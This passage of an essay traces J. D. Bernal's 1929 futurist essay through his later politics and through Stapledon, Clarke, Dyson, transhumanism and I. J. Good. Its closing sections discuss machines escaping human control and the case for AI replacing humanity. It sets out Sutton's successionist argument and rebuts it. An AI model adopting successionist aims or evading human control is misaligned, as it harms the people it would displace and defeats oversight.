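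Bernal accepted that existing rulers might build such a state but thought it could not last. The rulers would become less efficient, the intelligent people they had excluded would rebel more effectively, and revolution would follow. Only scientists could keep a population docile in the long run, presumably because they would take in the able people who might otherwise lead a revolt. Even the scientists would relapse into pedantry and become an ordinary aristocracy unless they kept extending their power over nature.

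Bernal's reply addresses stability, but Russell's complaint was about oppression. Of two governments that control their subjects' emotions, the one that lasts longer does more harm. Bernal also assumed that the methods of control would fail on the people rulers most needed to control, but a government that can make the masses docile can presumably do the same to a clever opponent. Russell had already doubted that scientists would rule any better. He wrote that technical knowledge does not make people sensible in their aims, and that physiologists might one day be able to inject the world's rulers with kindness but would not want to until they had taken the injection themselves.

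### Bernal's later record

Bernal spent much of the next thirty years working on how scientists and governments should deal with each other, so his career is some evidence about his reply to Russell. In 1931 a Soviet delegation arrived almost unannounced at a congress on the history of science in London, according to Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism*. The delegates presented science as a way to solve social and economic problems. Bernal visited Russia soon afterwards and helped form an informal movement to put British science to social use. Gary Werskey's *The Visible College* (1978), a collective biography of the scientific left, follows Bernal alongside Haldane, Lancelot Hogben, Hyman Levy and Joseph Needham. They were a minority in their profession, and their wider circle included Labour supporters as well as Communists.

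As his politics developed, Bernal wrote less as if scientists would become a separate class. In his essay *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1938) looked forward to science becoming "the common heritage of mankind" instead of the discipline of a few. He also declared that "science is communism", meaning that scientists willingly serve a common purpose and act on advice rather than orders. In 1929 he had described advice as how scientists would gradually take over government, but by 1938 he saw it as a model of how everyone might cooperate.

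His book of the same title, published in January 1939, argued that governments should plan and fund research on a large scale. The New York Review of Books observed that Bernal assumed only a socialist government would choose to do so, although most industrialized nations were using the techniques he described by the mid-1950s. Tribune notes that Britain adopted many of his ideas during the Second World War out of practical necessity. Large-scale planned research therefore proved feasible without the dictatorship of the proletariat that he had expected to come first.

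The chemist Michael Polanyi, who had visited the Soviet Union and disliked what he saw, thought that central planning would damage science. Fehér reconstructs his argument in *Science and Liberalism*, using his example of a giant jigsaw puzzle that several helpers must finish as quickly as possible. If each takes an equal share of the pieces and works alone, they will make hardany progress, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. They do much better by working on the same puzzle, where each can see what the others have placed and look for the next piece that fits. Polanyi called this coordination "by mutual adjustment of independent initiatives" in his 1960s essay "The Republic of Science". He argued that no authority could improve on it, because nobody can foresee the next important discovery. He wanted the state to support science but leave it independent, much as a king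 appoints and pays judges without telling them how to decide.

Polanyi's argument is especially awkward for Bernal because it applies to scientists as well as politicians. Polanyi said that even a committee of distinguished scientists could not forecast the progress of science, so a government of scientists would have the same difficulty. Fehér objects that the jigsaw shows only that outside direction is unnecessary, not that it is harmful. The jigsaw also leaves out money. Someone has to decide how much to spend on physics and how much on medicine, and researchers cannot settle that just by fitting their results together. A 1949 Spectator review of Bernal's essays sensibly treated the balance between central planning and originality as a question of degree.

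Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, was a harder case for Bernal. He rejected genetics and held that plants could pass on characteristics they had acquired during their lives. According to Fehér, Polanyi was already citing him in 1942 as an example of what happens to science under state direction. In 1948 Lysenko's doctrine became official policy with Stalin's support, and geneticists who opposed it lost their posts. Bernal defended Lysenko in print in 1949.

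The Lysenko affair bears on Bernal's idea of a state run by scientists, even though Stalin was no scientist. Lysenko was president of the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences, and he used the position to suppress other scientists. Bernal was one of the ablest physicists in Britain, and his training did not stop him from siding with a politically enforced doctrine against the evidence. The affair also counts against his prediction that excluded intelligent people would overthrow bad rulers, since Lysenko kept his influence until the mid-1960s.

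According to Tribune, Bernal was politically isolated by the 1950s because many of his former allies had grown less radical. He put much of his effort into the peace movement. In *World Without War* (1958) he argued that the scientists and money that governments devoted to armaments could instead help to end world poverty. In 1929 he had expected universal plenty to keep most people content while a minority left them behind, but in the later book universal plenty was the aim of the whole programme.

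## What later writers took from the essay, and how it compares with ideas about AI

Science-fiction writers used the essay's ideas for decades, "some knowingly, some ignorant of this small work", according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bernal, J D*. It is often hard to tell which writers knew the essay. Haldane had imagined joined minds and a divided humanity two years before Bernal, so a later novel with a group mind may owe Bernal nothing. A few writers did name him, however.

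### Stapledon and Clarke

Olaf Stapledon, an English philosopher who turned to fiction, acknowledged the essay most clearly. In his preface to the novel *Star Maker*, dated March 1937, he wrote that Bernal's "fascinating little book" had suggested certain ideas about artificial planets, and he hoped Bernal would not strongly disapprove of how he used them. According to his biographer in the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Robert Crossley* (2021), Stapledon received the essay as a gift in February 1936, while he was writing the novel.

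The acknowledgement covers only artificial planets, although minds also join together in *Star Maker*. Stapledon's earlier novel *Last and First Men* (1930) has a race of enormous brains that depend on machinery to stay alive, which is closer to Bernal's mechanized humans, but the novel came out six years before the gift. Crossley names Haldane's "The Last Judgment" as a rich source for that novel, though Stapledon thought many of Haldane's projections unjustified. Stapledon could have read a borrowed copy of Bernal's essay in 1929, but that is only a possibility.

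Arthur C. Clarke, the English science-fiction writer, found *Last and First Men* in Minehead public library when he was thirteen. He later said that no other book had influenced his life more, according to *Arthur's Favourites*, a page of his recollections. Bernal also influenced him. In *Profiles of the Future*, a book of predictions from the early 1960s, Clarke discussed the idea that machines might combine with us, which many people found even more horrifying than being replaced by them. He did not know who had thought of it first, but said it was "probably the physicist J. D. Bernal", in a passage quoted in a mailing-list post (Fehlinger, 2001). Samuel Butler's essay on tools as extra limbs and Francis Flagg's story of a man in a glass case were both earlier. Clarke wondered whether Bernal, by then a sixty-year-old Fellow of the Royal Society, ever remembered his "youthful indiscretion".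 The foreword Bernal wrote in 1968 shows that he remembered it fondly.

In the same chapter of *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke expected machines to become much more intelligent than their builders, a prediction Bernal never made. He also thought that even machines less intelligent than people might escape human control because of their speed. Clarke was therefore considering both replacement and merging, while Bernal had described only merging.

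By January 1964, Bernal's picture of humans merging with machines was familiar enough for Haldane to joke about it. He woke from a cancer operation with three tubes in him and wrote to Clarke that, to judge from some science fiction, this was "a foretaste of the future". Clarke told the story in *Galactic gadgetry* (Times Higher Education, 1995), where he also called Bernal's essay the most far-seeing volume of its series.

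The group mind in Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953) is a more doubtful case. At the end of the book the world's children lose their separate identities and join the Overmind, a cosmic intelligence that has absorbed many species. Samuelson (1973) connects this to "the Stapledonian fantasy of a group-mind" and does not mention Bernal. Reason's *Science Fiction in Perspective* also finds an echo of Stapledon there. Clarke may have known the essay by then. In April 1951 Bernal let the British Interplanetary Society down, and Clarke persuaded Haldane to address it at short notice. The society's members therefore at least knew of Bernal's interest in space, but that isn't evidence that Clarke had read him.

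The novel's plot is also evidence against Bernal as the source. Bernal's compound minds form through surgery and electrical links, whereas Clarke's children change suddenly, through something close to telepathy, and their parents cannot follow them. Clarke most likely took the idea of a group mind from Stapledon. Even an indirect debt to Bernal is uncertain, because Stapledon could have found the idea in Haldane's story about Venus.

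Engineers took up Bernal's idea for a space colony and named a design after him. A NASA summer study of space settlements in 1975 considered a "Bernal sphere", and the physicist Gerard O'Neill developed a version for about 10,000 people. It would have been roughly 500 metres across and would have spun to imitate gravity, whereas Bernal's colonists would have lived weightless.

### Dyson's lecture

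The fullest response to the essay came from Freeman Dyson, an English-born physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. On 16 May 1972, eight months after Bernal's death, he gave the third Bernal Lecture at Birkbeck College and said that Bernal had deeply influenced his ideas. Bernal may also have influenced him earlier, through Stapledon. In 1960 Dyson suggested that advanced civilizations might build shells around their suns to capture the escaping energy. Dainton's *Life without Space* reports that Dyson later said he took the idea from Stapledon. Bernal had also wanted to collect wasted sunlight, and Stapledon had borrowed Bernal's artificial planets. But Stapledon's acknowledgement does not mention shells around stars, so he may not have taken that idea from Bernal.

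Dyson thought the decisive advance since 1929 was molecular biology, and he used it to change Bernal's plan for space. Bernal had wanted to adapt people to space by removing most of the body, but Dyson preferred to make space habitable by growing trees on comets.

Dyson began by estimating the number of comets. About one a year falls close enough to the sun to evaporate. If this has gone on for the life of the solar system, billions must remain further out, and he put their combined surface area at a thousand to ten thousand times the earth's. The arithmetic is sound, since four and a half billion comets, each ten miles across, would have about seven thousand times the earth's surface area.

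Comets have water, carbon and nitrogen but lack warmth and air, so Dyson proposed redesigning the skin of leaves to block far-ultraviolet light, hold in water, let visible light through and lose very little heat. Trees with such leaves could live as far out as Saturn. Beyond that, each leaf would need a mirror to concentrate the sunlight. (Dyson called the mirror convex, but a convex mirror would spread the light.) Gravity on a ten-mile comet is so weak that a tree could grow outwards for hundreds of miles. It would send oxygen down to its roots, where people would live among the trunks.

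Dyson's other technology was the self-reproducing machine. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that such machines were possible in principle, with a program in place of DNA and machine tools in place of proteins. Dyson imagined a single "egg machine" whose offspring would grow into an industry able to build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. These machines would work on the moon and the asteroids and build the floating colonies Bernal had wanted. The solar system would then divide into a sunny inner region of machines and "giant bureaucracies", and an outer region of comets where small groups could live as they pleased.

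He acknowledged that unwise use of these machines could cause an ecological disaster. His only comment on who would command them was that their programs "will remain always under human control". He gave no argument for this, and his own comparison with living things is a reason to doubt it. Machines that copy themselves will sometimes make errors. If they compete for sunlight and rock, the copies that reproduce fastest will become the most common, whether or not they still do what people want. Bernal had been just as brief about how people would control artificial life.

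Dyson also predicted that people could travel into space at a reasonable price within about fifty years. He compared the Apollo spacecraft to the huge, fragile airships of the 1930s, which aeroplanes soon replaced. He said that, in principle, sending someone into space needs no more energy than flying them from New York to London. This is roughly right if we count only the passenger and luggage, and not the rocket and its fuel. Accelerating 100 kilograms to the earth's escape velocity of 11.2 kilometres per second takes ½ × 100 × 11,200² joules, or about 6.3 billion, and the fuel a modern airliner burns per passenger on the Atlantic crossing contains about that much energy.

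Dyson's fifty years ended in 2022. That April, three private passengers flew to the International Space Station for a reported $55 million each. Reusable rockets have made launches much cheaper, but Dyson had counted on hypersonic aircraft and heavy passenger traffic, and neither exists. Michael McNeil, who republished Dyson's Bernal Lecture in 2002, had already judged its technologies almost as unrealized as in Bernal's day. Dyson admitted that his grounds were no firmer than Bernal's.

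Dyson disagreed with Bernal about the devil. He mistakenly said Bernal had admitted in his 1968 foreword that the chapter on the devil was the least satisfactory part of the book, when Bernal had called it the most important. The error made Bernal seem less committed to psychology than he was, just as Dyson was about to reject it.

As Dyson understood him, Bernal had hoped to defeat the devil with socialist organization and applied psychology. Dyson put his trust in the qualities of the Pilgrims who settled Massachusetts in 1620, such as courage, unselfishness and good humour, and wanted humanity to preserve them for centuries. The Pilgrims' governor, William Bradford, had recorded quarrels over where to go, shortages of money and fear of disaster, and Dyson expected space settlers to face all three. Relying on these virtues is a serious alternative to Bernal's programme, but the aim of preserving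 them fits poorly with scattering people permanently across comets, since isolated populations diverge. By 1979 Dyson was writing of "a million species spreading through the galaxy".

### The transhumanist line

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to go far beyond their present physical and mental limits. In a 2005 history of the movement, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of its best-known advocates, mentioned Bernal among the futurists who followed Haldane's *Daedalus*. Bell and Taillandier give Bernal a much larger role, treating him and Haldane as the founders of a socialist transhumanism that liberals later took over.

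In Bell and Taillandier's account, the biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. He shared Bernal's hope that humanity could transcend itself, but he opposed Soviet science, doubted that people would settle in space and ruled out any division of the species. Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-American futurist who renamed himself FM-2030, brought back the idea of space colonies. He also expected computers implanted in the brain to blur the boundary between one person and many. Bell and Taillandier say that this echoed Bernal's group mind, which is a claim about resemblance rather than influence. From 1988 the British philosopher Max More led the extropians, libertarians who wanted to replace the state with private contracts. Bostrom and others founded a rival association in 1998, partly to make room for other political views.

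Bell and Taillandier describe two further shifts, from Britain to the United States and from biology to computing. The second shift applies more to Haldane than to Bernal, who preferred surgery and machinery to breeding. That preference put Bernal closer to the later movement than to his own generation.

The reliance on an elite remained despite these changes. Bernal expected scientists to become the government. Bostrom has considered a "singleton", a single authority making decisions for the whole world, which might be an AI. Bell and Taillandier describe this as rule by an enlightened elite that would eventually be nonhuman, whereas Bernal's rulers would start out as people, even if they didn't remain human.

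### Good's machine and Bernal's brains

Bernal's essay does not describe machines designing better machines. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described this step in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

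Whether there is an explosion depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose the first redesign takes a year, and each new machine works twice as fast as the one before. If every redesign needs the same amount of work, the next takes six months and the one after that three. An endless series would take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years, so in practice some physical limit would stop it. If each redesign needs twice as much work as the last, each takes a year and progress is rapid but steady. If each needs three times as much, each takes longer than the last and progress slows. Good did not show which case would hold. He thought it fairly probable that a machine of ordinary human ability could become ultraintelligent at double the cost.

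Good was less confident about the consequences. An economist had valued the life's work of John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million, and he suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". Good also raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant.

Good listed more than a hundred references, none of them to Bernal. He may have met some of Bernal's ideas in science fiction, since he said the point about controlling such machines was seldom made outside it, but his central argument did not come from the essay.

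Bernal described part of Good's loop, since his transformed surgeons would be better able to transform others. But every new recruit would first spend at least sixty years as an ordinary human, so human lifetimes would limit the speed of improvement until people learned to replace the brain itself. Good's machines could start designing their successors as soon as someone switched them on. Good also expected computer pulses to be perhaps a million times as fast as the brain's.

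Current thinking about superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking, includes a version of Bernal's route. According to Bell and Taillandier, Bostrom considered two ways to reach it. One was to simulate human minds on computers, a scenario that the roboticist Hans Moravec made famous, and the other was to engineer an AI directly. Simulation resembles Bernal's replacement of the brain, though it copies the brain instead of changing it gradually. Engineering an AI directly does not involve preserving an existing human mind.

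So far, engineered AI has advanced much further than the merging of human brains with machines. The AI systems of 2026 write software, prove theorems and hold conversations, and they contain no living brain. They learned a great deal from human writing, so they inherit something from humanity, but it is closer to what a reader gets from a library than to the continuous life Bernal wanted to preserve.

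Bernal considered how superior minds might manage ordinary people, and expected scientists to keep the masses in "perfect docility". Good used almost the same word for the machine, but he was asking how ordinary people might control a mind superior to their own. Bernal did not need to ask this because his superior minds were to be former people, although he never showed that they would treat ordinary people kindly.

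### Should AI replace people?

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Its best moral argument is that the value of a life depends on what its mind can experience and do, not on what that mind is made of. Bell and Taillandier report that Bostrom and his colleagues recognized special obligations to create the descendants with the highest moral capacity, whether biological or machine. On this view, refusing to make way for better minds would be like parents refusing to let their children surpass them.

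In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AIs or enhanced humans will inevitably succeed present-day humans. He reasoned that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will discover how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power. He thought people could choose to regard AIs as their offspring.

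Like Sutton, Bernal expected a new kind of mind to gain power without any general decision. He thought most people would leave its makers alone until it was too late. But his distinction between the future of fate and the future of desire exposes a gap in Sutton's argument. Even if all four of Sutton's steps are correct, they show only that succession will happen, not that anyone should welcome it.

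The case against successionism starts from the point that a more capable being is not necessarily a more valuable one. A machine could outthink every human being and still feel nothing, and if such machines replaced humanity, no one would be left to benefit. Good asked in 1965 whether a machine could feel pain, and there is still no agreed test. A successor might also pursue goals of no value. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers cannot choose an AI system's goals because they grow the system instead of designing it. Parents have some reason to expect their children to share their concerns, but on this account nobody has a similar reason to trust an AI. Even an admirable successor would have no right to remove people without their consent.

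Bernal's views partly support each side of this dispute. He accepted that the human heritage might dwindle to a relic, which few opponents of successionism would accept. But he insisted on continuity of consciousness, which a machine built from scratch would lack. The objection about consent also applies to him, because he considered reducing the number of unaltered humans if there was not enough room.

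### Merging as a response to AI

Some technologists propose merging humans with machines to avoid being replaced by them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merger was probably the best case for humanity, because two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a company Altman helped found that develops links between brains and computers. The argument for merging is that people who are part of the most capable minds do not have to control those minds from outside. Bernal also proposed a merger, but he wanted to escape death and the limits of the body, and had no rival machines to keep up with.

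The main objection to merging people with machines is that the brain would eventually slow the machine down. I. J. Good thought very close partnerships between people and machines would perform the best intellectual feats only until someone built an ultraintelligent machine. If one-tenth of the work in a joint task has to pass through the brain, the whole task can go at most ten times faster, even if the machine does the rest instantly. A machine working alone has no such limit, so a company or an army in a hurry would have a strong reason to leave the human out. Bernal would answer by replacing the brain as well, but the more of it surgeons replaced, the less the merger would protect the person who had agreed to it.

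Merging would also take surgery, time and money, and many people would refuse it, as Bernal expected. Even if merging settled the conflict between people and machines, it could leave another between people who had merged and those who had not.
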